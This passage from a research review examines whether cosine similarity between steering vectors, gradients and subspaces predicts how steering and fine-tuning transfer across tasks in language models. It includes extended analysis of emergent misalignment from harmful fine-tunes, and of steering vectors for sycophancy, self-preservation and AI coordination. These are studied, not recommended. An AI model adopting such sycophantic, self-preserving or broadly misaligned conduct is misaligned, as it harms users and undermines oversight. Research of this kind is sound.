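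| Number comparison (2) | 0.32 to 0.40 | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.13 to −0.05 | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.50 |
| Agreement (2) | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.53 to 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.95 to 2.20 | −0.01 |
| Factual recall (1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 to 0.82 | −0.01 to 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Indirect object (6) | −0.21 to −0.12 | −0.08 to −0.04 | −0.16 to −0.12 | −0.46 to −0.16 | 0.67 |

Zhang and colleagues found no heads dedicated to the pronoun tasks, although these tasks had similar gradients. The agreement heads helped more with pronouns than with agreement itself, so the model seems to handle pronouns with components that also serve other tasks. Similar tasks therefore don't always have components dedicated to them.

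The labels depend partly on the method. The researchers supplied the families in advance and set the threshold for "universal" at the 90th percentile of the scores. About 17 units would have passed that threshold even if the tasks shared very little, so the causal test is better evidence than the label. The positions of the units shared by all tasks also varied between models. Pythia-160M has the same overall structure and showed nearly the same families, but its shared units were in the middle and later layers.

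### The same task in two kinds of prompt

An instruction such as "Give the capital of Japan" and a list of countries with their capitals specify the same task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use the same attention heads for both. The researchers applied the logit lens to each head's output and looked for words that describe the task. For antonyms, some heads gave "opposite" or "reverse". The researchers called a head a lexical task head if a word from a prepared list was among its top ten in at least 10% of prompts.

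Across 17 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the two kinds of prompt shared an average of 73% of these heads. Related tasks also used many of the same heads, but a head could produce different output for each task, so a shared head is not evidence of a shared direction. For example, one head produced words for cities when the task was to name a capital, and words for companies when the task was to name a product's maker.

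To test whether the heads do the same job in both kinds of prompt, the researchers averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one kind and inserted the averages into a prompt containing only a country's name. Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, naming the country's currency, did not have this effect. This steering transfer between prompt formats for the same task recovered between 10% and 90% of normal performance, depending on the task, so other mechanisms must also contribute.

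Davidson and colleagues reported in 2025 that function vectors derived from instructions come from mostly different attention heads than those derived from examples. A model can therefore represent the same task in two ways, only one of which is largely independent of the prompt's format.

Lexical task heads also help explain some mistakes. In a list of products and their makers, the pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea" fits the task of naming a product's country equally well. Prompts with this pair activated the heads for makers less and the heads for countries more. This resembles the mixing of tasks in the small transformers, although the researchers didn't measure probabilities here.

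### Reading a task without being able to move it

A classifier can identify a task from an activation even when that activation can't make the model perform the task. Li and colleagues tested for both abilities on 14 simple tasks in three Gemma 3 models. They trained linear classifiers to identify the task from the activation at each token of a prompt. They also copied activations from various tokens to the matching positions in a prompt without examples, and checked whether the model then performed the task.

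The classifiers could reliably identify the task throughout the prompt, but copying worked well mainly at the colon just before an answer. It mostly failed at other formatting tokens, such as the "Q" that introduces a question or the line break before "A". The main results were similar in Qwen3 models.

As with probes for truth, a classifier may rely on something that later layers don't use. After several French translations, an activation might only record that French words have appeared, which is enough to distinguish translation from counting. If tasks differed along one direction at the "Q" and another at the colon, and only the second affected the answer, a classifier could identify the task perfectly at both tokens, but copying the activation would work only at the colon.

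More examples usually made the vector at the colon more effective. When the answer consisted of several independent parts, such as the antonyms of three words, the vector's influence weakened from one part to the next.

Copying can also fail when the model does use the information. In two tasks, counting the colours or the fruits in a short list, the models became much more accurate with more examples, but a vector taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that the model does not condense the steps needed for counting into one token, or that inserting a vector cannot restart those steps. If the necessary information is spread over several tokens, a classifier may identify the task at every one of them even though copying any single activation fails.

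## Does similarity predict whether steering carries over?

The cosine between two steering vectors only weakly predicts steering transfer, in which a vector taken from one task changes behaviour as intended on another. In the largest study, adding the cosine barely improved predictions that already accounted for the task. In two others, its correlation with transfer was between 0.2 and 0.4. A mathematical reason to expect this is that a vector's effect depends on how the model's later layers respond to it, which the cosine doesn't measure.

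### Different vectors can have the same effect

Let b(h) be a number that measures a behaviour when the activation at some layer is h. It could be the log-probability of a correct answer minus that of a wrong one. The gradient g lists how quickly b changes as each entry of h increases. For a small steering vector v,

b(h + v) ≈ b(h) + g·v

so only the part of v that lies along g matters. If g is (1, 0, 0), the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) both raise b by 1, although they are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. Conversely, (0.1, 1, 0) and (−0.1, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0.98 and opposite effects. This happens in real models too: Nadaf cites a case in which more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors produced the same behaviour.

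Steering transfer involves the source's vector, the target's own vector and the target's gradient. The cosine compares the two steering vectors, but the effect on the target depends on the source's vector and the target's gradient. Let c be the cosine between the two steering vectors, and q the cosine between the target's own vector and its gradient. The cosine between the source's vector and the target's gradient can then be anywhere in the range

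cq ± √(1 − c²) √(1 − q²)

If the target's own vector lies exactly along the gradient, q is 1 and the range shrinks to the single value c. A source vector with a cosine of 0.8 then has 80% of the effect of a target vector of the same length. If q is 0.3, with the same cosine, the range runs from −0.33 to 0.81, so the source vector could work almost three times as well as the target's own or have the opposite effect. When both vectors lie along their own tasks' gradients, the cosine measures how similar those gradients are. It becomes a less reliable measure the further the vectors are from the gradients.

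As with probe directions, the cosine depends on the scale of each coordinate. Suppose a model stored the second coordinate at ten times its size and its later layers compensated. The model would behave as before, but (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) would become (1, 10, 0) and (1, −10, 0), and their cosine would change from 0 to −0.98. Storing the coordinate at a tenth of its size would instead give +0.98. Nadaf explains that Park and colleagues proposed a different inner product, under which the probing and steering directions for a concept should agree, but Nadaf uses the plain cosine.

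The formula holds only for small vectors, and researchers often use large ones. It predicts that subtracting a vector will have the opposite effect to adding it, but Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a case where this failed. A judge rated models' free-form answers for hallucination from 0 to 4. The average rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 whether Raj added or subtracted the hallucination vector.

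### Transfer between wordings of one task

Nadaf's study of function vectors has the most data. It covers 12 tasks, each with eight prompt wordings, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". Nadaf computed a vector for each wording from 15 prompts with worked examples and 15 without, then added it to prompts in each of the other seven wordings. That gives 56 ordered pairs per task and 4,032 across all tasks and six models. Both wordings in a pair belong to the same task, so the study did not test transfer between task families, such as whether a vector for antonyms helps with translation.

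Most vectors carried over well. The table gives accuracy for some of the tasks in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Same wording | Other wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Plurals | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| English to Spanish | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Antonyms | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Capitals | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Colours of objects | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Steering did not carry over better between wordings of the same style. In the same model, accuracy averaged 0.42 between two wordings of the same style, such as two questions, and 0.44 between wordings of different styles.

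The cosine between two wordings' vectors had almost no relationship with transfer. Across all tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.20 to +0.13 depending on the model. Nadaf predicted each pair's accuracy first from its task's average alone, then from that average and the cosine together. The average explained 40 to 59% of the variation. Adding the cosine raised R² by at most 0.011, from 0.512 to 0.523 in the instruction-tuned Llama.

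A vector's accuracy on its own wording was a far better predictor, correlating at 0.80 to 0.93 with its accuracy on other wordings. When steering failed on a new wording, the vector had usually done poorly on its own wording too. Some of this correlation probably reflects differences between tasks, since a model that is good at plurals will respond to almost any vector for them. Steering accuracy also correlated closely with how well the model did the task without examples or steering (r = 0.72 to 0.87).

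The study is weaker evidence against the cosine than these numbers suggest. The cosines between vectors for the same task may vary too little to predict much. The analysis also seems to count each pair many times. In base Llama, Nadaf reports 4,616 cases with a cosine above 0.80 and an accuracy below 0.40, but the model has only 672 ordered pairs. The p-values for the correlations imply more than 10,000 observations per model. Presumably these totals include the same pair at different layers. Function vectors work at some layers and fail at others, and two vectors can be very similar at a layer where neither works.

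### A negative correlation that came from mixing tasks

In an earlier study of three tasks in one model, Nadaf found a correlation of −0.572, which seemed to show that more similar vectors transfer worse. This was Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data disappears or reverses within each group. Steering barely worked on two of the three tasks, even with the original wording. If the vectors for those tasks are very similar to each other, many pairs will have a high cosine and near-zero accuracy.

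Four invented pairs illustrate the effect. On a task where steering works, a pair with a cosine of 0.4 has an accuracy of 0.60, and a pair with a cosine of 0.6 has an accuracy of 0.70. On a task where steering fails, a pair with a cosine of 0.8 has an accuracy of 0.00, and a pair with a cosine of 0.95 has an accuracy of 0.05. Within each task, the pair with the higher cosine transfers better, but the correlation between cosine and accuracy across all four pairs is −0.84.

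With 12 tasks the strong negative correlation disappeared, but a milder version of the paradox remained in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, where the overall correlation was negative and the average within a task was +0.14. Nadaf explains this by saying that easy tasks had high cosines and good transfer, while hard tasks had varied cosines and poor transfer. But that pattern would produce a positive overall correlation, since a negative one requires the tasks that transfer poorly to have the higher cosines.

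Vectors can also be similar and all fail to steer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what influenced its answer. In Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors from different question sets had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 but no effect on behaviour. In Gemma 3 12B, most of the vectors were closely aligned, with cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.91. The exception came from layer 3, much earlier than the others, so its low similarities may reflect the choice of layer more than the questions.

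### Steering one behaviour with another's vector

Raj tested transfer between different behaviours, which is closer to transfer between task families. The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction by humans, desire for self-preservation, preference for immediate reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. Raj steered with one behaviour's mean-difference vector and measured how this changed the probability that the model chose the answer showing another behaviour.

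Raj scaled every vector to 20% of the length of a typical activation at its layer, so that differences in strength would not distort the comparison. Raj tested all 42 ordered pairs of the seven behaviours at seven depths in four models, for 1,176 measurements. Within each model and depth, Raj ranked the pairs by cosine and by effect and correlated the ranks. The correlation averaged 0.29 overall and ranged from 0.21 to 0.37 across the four models.

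The 1,176 measurements are not independent, because each behaviour appears in many of them. Raj allowed for this by reassigning the seven behaviour labels in all 5,040 possible ways and recomputing the correlation each time. The p-value of 0.0002 is 1/5,040, so the correct labels gave a stronger correlation than any other assignment. The relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ranks.

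When Raj ignored signs, the correlation between the size of the cosine and the size of the effect was only 0.04. The cosine helped predict whether a vector would raise or lower another behaviour, but not by how much. A possible reason, based on the first-order formula, is that some behaviours have longer gradients and so respond more to any vector, which changes the size of an effect but not its sign. The cosine between two vectors is also the same whichever vector comes first, so it can't explain why a refusal vector would change sycophancy more than a sycophancy vector changes refusal.

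The effects were also small, which makes their sizes hard to predict. They averaged 3.6 percentage points at the most responsive depth, about two-fifths of the way through the model, and 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths. By comparison, vectors shifted their target behaviours by about 12 points when Raj chose the layer and strength for each.

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports a relationship of similar strength in models that produce both text and images. A vector for happy versus sad can come from either medium, and the study tests whether it works in the other. Across 63 measurements in three models, the cosine similarity between the text and image vectors had a rank correlation of 0.38 with transfer and an ordinary correlation of 0.22. The relationship varied considerably between models, and between text-to-image and image-to-text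 transfer.

### The same behaviour in a new subject or format

Raj also tested whether a sycophancy vector from one subject works on another, using natural-language processing (NLP) and politics as the two subjects. The vector moved answers in the intended direction in 14 of 16 combinations of model, subject and sign, and the effect was clearly distinguishable from zero in nine of those 14. Among the nine combinations where the vector clearly worked on its own subject, the median effect on the other subject was 46.5% as large as the effect on its own.

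This percentage depends on both how good the vector is and how easily steering changes answers to the new questions. The table shows how much, in percentage points, vectors that discourage sycophancy lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test questions | Vector from NLP questions | Vector from political questions |
|---|---|---|
| NLP | 26.4 | 8.5 |
| Politics | 7.0 | 3.2 |

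By Raj's measure, the NLP vector kept 27% of its effect when applied to political questions, while the political vector kept 266% when applied to NLP questions. These percentages differ so much because political answers were harder to move, and the NLP vector actually had the larger effect on both subjects. Comparing each vector with the one made from the subject being tested avoids this problem. On political questions, the NLP vector did at least as well as the political vector.

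Changing the format can have a larger effect than changing the subject. Raj derived vectors from questions with two possible answers, then tested them on free writing. Steering towards sycophancy raised its average rating from 2.29 to 2.77, and steering against it lowered the rating to 1.35. But steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal rating, from 2.62 to 2.51, and the hallucination vector had the same effect whether Raj added or subtracted it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) finds that vectors for writing style often change in strength when applied to summaries and emails. Vectors for second-person narration and for text organised under headers transferred poorly, while one for writing in the style of a tweet became stronger.

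### Human values

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger link between geometry and transfer, but it compares steering methods rather than pairs of vectors. It uses Schwartz's psychological theory of human values, which arranges values in a circle. Compatible values, such as caring for others and concern for equality, are close together, and conflicting ones, such as independence and conformity, are on opposite sides. The 20 values are spaced 18 degrees apart, so the theoretical similarity between two values k steps apart is cos(18° × k).

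They computed a vector for each value with seven steering methods in two models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Four methods use differences between activations for contrasting answers, and the other three optimise a vector to change the model's output. For each method, they subtracted the average of the 20 vectors, computed the cosine for every pair of values, and correlated these cosines with the theory's similarities. The correlations were 0.27 to 0.51 for the activation-based methods and −0.05 to 0.12 for the optimised ones.

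To measure transfer, they steered towards each value and recorded the change in accuracy on the other 19, which gives 380 ordered pairs per method. Steering towards some values has a strong effect in general, and some values improve easily, so they subtracted the average for each source and each target. A method then scored well if steering towards a value helped its neighbours on the circle and hurt its opposites. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, the transfer score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how well the cosines matched the theory, and 0.78 with the improvement on the steered value itself.

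Fourteen points are too few to show that geometry is the better predictor. A 95% interval around 0.84 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.95, which includes 0.78. The difference was larger (0.18) for a second transfer score that uses only ranks, but it comes from the same 14 points.

Much of the correlation could also come from the difference between the two types of method. Eight of the points come from activation-based methods and six from optimised ones, and Abootorabi and colleagues report that the two groups separate cleanly on both geometry and transfer. Full separation between groups of these sizes would give an average rank correlation of 0.74 even if the order within each group were random. The result therefore doesn't show that the cosine between the vectors for two particular values predicts transfer between them.

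Steering strength could explain part of the difference between the groups. In Qwen, most of the optimised vectors improved their own value about as much as the activation-based ones did. In Llama, they gained only 6 to 7.5 percentage points, while three of the four activation-based methods gained 17.6 to 19.9. But strength probably doesn't explain all of it, because every activation-based method still did better than every optimised one in both models on a measure of whether transfer declines with distance around the circle, not by how much.

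### Shared failures in robot control

In robot control, how well similarity predicted transfer depended on which subspaces the researchers compared. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Their method multiplies the activations by a matrix instead of adding a vector to them. The matrix preserves directions that are prominent in successful attempts and weakens those prominent in failed ones.

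When the matrix built on one task was applied to another, the success rate tended to improve more if the two tasks' failure subspaces overlapped more, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.49 on two sets of simulated tasks. Overlap between success subspaces had no clear relationship with the improvement (absolute correlations below 0.13).

Miao and colleagues conclude that shared failures drive the transfer. This is plausible, since the method works partly by suppressing failure directions. However, their plot shows the success activations clustering in much the same way for every task. If success overlap hardly varies between pairs of tasks, it can't predict transfer well, even if success directions matter.

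### General and specific truth directions

For truth, directions that work on many tasks do not necessarily make good steering vectors. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with one general truth direction and 14 specific ones, obtained by removing directions in stages. They used about 1,000 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then measured how steering changed

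log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general one lowered it by 0.07. These changes are small. If a model gives the correct answer twice the probability of the wrong one, the correct answer has 66.7% of their combined probability. Steering would change that to 67.8% with a typical specific direction and 65.1% with the general one.

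The effects were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly preferred the correct answer, and minimal where it preferred the wrong one. Directions that helped made the wrong answer less likely without changing the probability of the correct one. Steering therefore reinforced knowledge the model was already using and rarely corrected a mistake.

The choice of test questions may explain the difference. Most of the specific directions came from factual or similar statements, which resemble the test questions, while the general direction also had to separate sycophantic lies from honest answers. The sycophancy direction lowered the score even more than the general one did, which suggests the sycophancy examples made the general direction worse at steering factual answers. A test on sycophantic answers might have ranked the directions differently.

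The experiment can't directly test the suggestion by Ying and colleagues that the general direction is only a combination of specific ones. General directions were removed first, so the 14 specific directions are at right angles to the general one and cannot combine to form it. The general direction does seem to affect the later layers, because its effect was slightly larger in size than that of the average specific direction. To first order, reversing its sign would have improved the score by 0.07.

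A general direction may also steer badly because it comes from a probe. All of their directions are probe weights, which Sadeghi and Becker found can steer less well than mean differences, perhaps because some components only cancel noise. A general probe has to cope with noise from many datasets, so it may contain more of these components than a specific one. Steering with the mean difference between true and false examples, averaged over all the datasets, would show whether a general direction steers badly because it is general or because it comes from a probe.

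## Does similarity predict what training on one task does to another?

Training transfer, the effect of training on one task on a model's performance or conduct on another, seems to be stronger between tasks whose training pushes the model in similar directions. But the closest fit between similarity and transfer comes from only six pairs of science topics. Between broader families of tasks, such as code and mathematics, training on one often helps with the other but not the reverse, which a symmetric measure such as cosine similarity can't explain. The strongest example of a direction shared by several training sets is the one for emergent misalignment, the broad bad conduct that can follow narrow harmful training. But researchers have compared this direction only among models with the same starting point, and it changes when the training data are code instead of advice.

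### Gradients and grammar

There is a mathematical reason to expect a link. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the error on tasks A and B, this time for the model's weights instead of its activations. A small training step on A moves the weights by −ηg_A, where η is the step size, so

change in B's error ≈ −η (g_A·g_B)

Training on A therefore helps B if their gradients point in the same direction, harms B if they point in opposite directions, and has no effect on B if they are at right angles. This holds only for a small step, because both gradients change during training.

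In *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2024) tested this on grammar, using models with 27 to 203 million parameters. Each of their 67 tasks used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "John did not see anything" and the ungrammatical "John did see anything". They subtracted one sentence's gradient from the other's, which cancels most of what the sentences have in common, and kept only the weights where the difference was large, about 5% of the total. They then trained a copy of the model on each task and measured how its accuracy changed on every other task.

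In the largest model, the overlap between two tasks' sets of weights correlated with transfer at only 0.39, while the cosine between the gradients within that overlap correlated at 0.69. Overlap alone is not enough to predict transfer because two tasks can depend on the same weights, but training on them can push those weights in opposite directions. Weber and colleagues expected the product of the cosine and the overlap to predict transfer better than the cosine alone, but its correlation was only 0.46.

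### Compressing training into one vector per layer

Cai and colleagues looked for a similar link in activations. They trained models by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a program could check. They then froze the original model and trained one vector for each of 16 layers to make the frozen model imitate the reinforcement-trained one. The model adds the same vectors at every token of every prompt. In Qwen3 4B, the vectors together contain 40,960 numbers, about one for every 100,000 parameters in the model.

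On most of the tasks, which covered mathematics, science, code and following instructions, these vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning. They worked poorly in layers near the output and were much worse at imitating models trained without reinforcement learning.

Cai and colleagues trained the same model separately on physics, chemistry, materials and biology. For each topic, they extracted four vectors per layer, each at right angles to the earlier ones. Their alignment score for two topics is the sum of the cosines between same-numbered vectors, averaged over layers, so it can range from −4 to 4. They plotted this score against transfer, which is the gain on a target topic from training on another topic, as a share of the gain from training on the target itself. A straight line fitted the points with an R² of 0.91.

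This result comes from six pairs drawn from four science topics. Six independent pairs would give a 95% interval for R² of roughly 0.4 to 0.99, and these pairs are not independent because each topic appears in several of them. The study also evaluated only six of the twelve ordered pairs that four topics can form. Testing the other six would show how much transfer differs by direction, which the alignment score cannot capture because it is the same both ways.

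All four topics also use multiple-choice questions with the same instructions for presenting the answer. Some of the transfer may come from learning to follow those instructions, which would help on any of the topics.

### Eight vectors for one task

The same method shows that a task can have more than one direction. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Cai and colleagues extracted eight vectors per layer for science questions and tested each one separately. Accuracy was 67.5% with the first vector and 62.0% with the eighth, which was at right angles to the other seven at every layer. The 5.5-point drop matters more if the untrained model already scored close to 62%, because the eighth vector would then have added little. In larger models, the later vectors' accuracy stayed closer to that of the first.

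If two laboratories each kept a different one of these vectors, they would find a cosine of 0 between their directions for the same task. This is consistent with the first-order argument about steering, because a vector needs only some component along the gradient to have an effect. If eight orthogonal vectors of equal length have equal effects, none can have a cosine above 1/√8, or about 0.35, with the gradient. So a cosine near 0 between the physics and biology vectors would not show that the physics vector fails on biology.

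The alignment score can still be informative, because training finds the vectors in a fairly reproducible order. When Cai and colleagues varied the training method, vectors with the same number resembled each other more than vectors with different numbers did. The score compares only the solutions that training finds first, not others that would also work.

Measures based on variance would mostly miss these vectors. Only 1 to 2% of their squared length lay along the top tenth of the original model's principal components, compared with 10% for a random vector. Containment and principal angles usually start from those top components, so the similarity they give for two topics may not reflect what the training changed.

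### Mathematics, code and general tasks

Few studies compare geometry with training transfer across broader task families. No symmetric measure can fully predict transfer, because transfer between two tasks can differ by direction. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on code raised a model's mathematics score by 9.4, while fine-tuning on mathematics lowered its code score by 1.05. Similarity between the training texts did not predict transfer either. MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, was very similar to a mathematics dataset, but the two showed almost no positive transfer.

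*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry after reinforcement learning. Training Qwen3 4B on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles improved its mathematics in every case, but its logic and puzzle skills improved mainly when it trained on the same kind of problem.

Another idea is that training transfers well when it changes the model's activations only slightly. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 14B only on mathematics, by reinforcement learning or by imitating solutions from a stronger model. They then reduced the activations to two dimensions and measured how far they had moved on each kind of task. The table gives their results for general tasks such as conversation and following instructions.

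| Training on mathematics | Average score on general tasks | Shift in activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.2 | 36.9 |
| Imitation, with long reasoning | 21.1 | 38.2 |
| Imitation, without long reasoning | 29.0 | 113.7 |

Huan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning transfers better because it keeps the model's representations stable. The results on the general tasks don't support this well. The first two kinds of training moved the activations by almost the same amount, but their scores differed by 32 points, and the model with by far the largest shift did not have the lowest score. Measuring the size of a shift also ignores its direction, which determines whether the change helps or harms the target task.

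*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) takes direction into account. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned features. The method estimates which features training will change and how closely they relate to a target domain. For reinforcement learning, the measure correlated much more strongly with actual transfer when the researchers replaced the estimated features with the ones that had changed, which can be identified only after training.

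*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ten training runs, each on a different robot control task. Tasks with more closely aligned updates also tended to benefit from the same runs. The correlation averaged 0.50 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.79 across tasks. This comparison uses two tasks' responses to all ten runs, so it does not directly test whether training on one task helps the other.

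### Harmful fine-tunes with a common direction

Soligo and colleagues (2025) published the main evidence that harmful fine-tunes share a direction. They computed mean-difference directions for models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets, and the cosine similarities between these directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Nadaf (2026) reviews this evidence in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

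Soligo and colleagues also ablated the direction, which means subtracting each activation's component along it. Ablating it at every layer cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and doing so at a single layer cut the rate to 4%. Ablating the same direction in two models fine-tuned on other data removed 90% of the misalignment in one and 78% in the other.

Nadaf points out that all these models were light fine-tunes of one released model. The cosines therefore show that several updates to the same starting point agree, but they don't show whether separately built models would agree. Models with a common origin can keep a shared direction through a good deal of later training. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained to improve one model's mathematics usually also helped related models, such as the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

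Emergent misalignment also appeared consistently across repeated training runs in only 2 of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, and larger models were more susceptible.

### The same advice written as code

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) noticed that the datasets that shared a direction also shared a format, since all of them consisted of requests for advice. They compared directions across formats, using models fine-tuned from the same starting point. One dataset consisted of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote this dataset and the medical one as short programs.

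| Starting model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice, medical advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

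Medical advice and aesthetic preferences have little in common, but their directions were closer to each other than those for two versions of the same medical advice. Format also changed how far the misalignment spread. Across the rewritten datasets, training data in code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the same content in conversational format.

Noise could account for some of the low cosines, because code-format training may have produced too few misaligned answers to give a reliable direction.

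More surprisingly, ablating the insecure-code direction in the Olmo model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 15.28%. Ablating the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%. One possible reason for the increase is that the medical model's activations lay towards the aligned end of the insecure-code direction, so ablating it removed something that kept the rate down. The comparison lists only these three conditions, so ablating an unrelated direction might also have raised the rate.

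### Shared attention heads and weights

Models with similar misalignment directions could still produce them in different ways. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for common components in three fine-tunes of Qwen 2.5 3B, trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved a later activation along the misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five on this measure for all three models.

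They then gave each fine-tuned model the original outputs for its own top five heads. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Fine-tune | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced one model's outputs at these heads with another's, they recovered 59 to 119% of the heads' effect on its preference for misaligned answers.

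The experiment used nine test prompts, one starting model and one training run per dataset. Random selection would almost never pick the same three heads each time. But the models began with the same weights, so heads that strongly influence later layers might rank highly after any fine-tuning. Applying the same ranking to a model fine-tuned on harmless data would test this.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) provides evidence that the sharing affects training transfer. The researchers identified important weights using one harmful domain, removed them, and fine-tuned the model on another harmful domain. This often reduced the resulting emergent misalignment.

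### A persona subspace that precedes the training

If harmful fine-tunes agree because of something in their shared starting model, that something should be detectable in the starting model itself. Nadaf had Qwen 2.5 14B read identical responses twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the same speaker was described as cautious. The main directions of difference between the two readings formed a four-dimensional "persona" subspace for each of four domains (code, medicine, finance and sports). On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, these subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. However, random subspaces are an easy baseline to beat, and subspaces for writing style, obtained in the same way, overlapped even more (0.80).

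The causal tests are stronger evidence. Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding a vector from the persona subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

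But the projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. Adherence to that behaviour fell from 0.90 to 0, so there may have been no narrow behaviour left to generalise. When Nadaf applied the projection only after fine-tuning, it removed just 36% of the misalignment. All of these results come from one model.

Transfer between finance and medicine was again asymmetric. Training on bad financial advice raised the model's log-probability preference for misaligned answers to medical questions by 51, while training on bad medical advice raised it by only 11 on financial questions. Yet the harmful fine-tunes shifted the model's activations in very similar ways, with a sharing score of 0.90 out of 1.

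### What the first training step shows

Nadaf also measured whether the first step of training would push the model towards misaligned answers, much as the gradient formula suggests. One comparison was between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material, which earlier work had found to cause much less misalignment. The step on plain insecure code pushed slightly harder, by about 7% of the effect that the two had in common. But a step on ordinary harmless chat pointed more closely towards misalignment than either, with a cosine of 0.023 against 0.019 for plain insecure code. Ranking the three datasets by cosine would therefore have marked the chat data as the most dangerous.

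Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared the same two presentations of insecure code and found that their gradients often pointed in opposite directions. Giordani concludes that harmful training erodes the model's earlier safety training, which would explain a broad effect without any new harmful persona. But Giordani subtracted the average gradient before making the comparison. If two equally large groups have average gradients a and b, subtracting the overall average leaves (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, which are exact opposites however similar a and b were. The opposite directions are therefore compatible with Nadaf's finding that the effects of the two kinds of code had a correlation of 0.99 across prompts.

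### Predicting where misalignment will appear

Even when a training set causes misalignment, some questions bring it out far more than others. Li and colleagues tried to predict which ones using only the model before fine-tuning. They averaged its activations over the training prompts and measured the cosine distance from this average to each of 822 prompts from real users. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harmfulness.

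Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before harmful training. These correlations are for averages of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, which removes much of the scatter. If the scatter is independent from prompt to prompt, −0.73 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.2 for individual prompts. Li and colleagues also reported the correlation for the best layer in each case, although many other layers gave a similar pattern.

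Distance may partly reflect how open-ended a prompt is. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, and such prompts leave more room for a harmful answer. The insecure code dataset did not show this pattern. Distance was also a poor predictor of the effect of small changes to a prompt. Adding random tokens to the end of a question could greatly change how harmful the answers were, but the correlation with distance was only −0.06 to −0.12.

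*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) examines how the effect spreads to other prompts. Fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. At the last token of the prompt, the shifts were more similar for questions whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning.

Activations recorded before the harmful training also explained 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between individual questions. However, this required fitting a model to scores measured after the training, so the method cannot forecast the effect of a dataset before anyone has trained on it.

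## What would a study have to do to forecast transfer from geometry?

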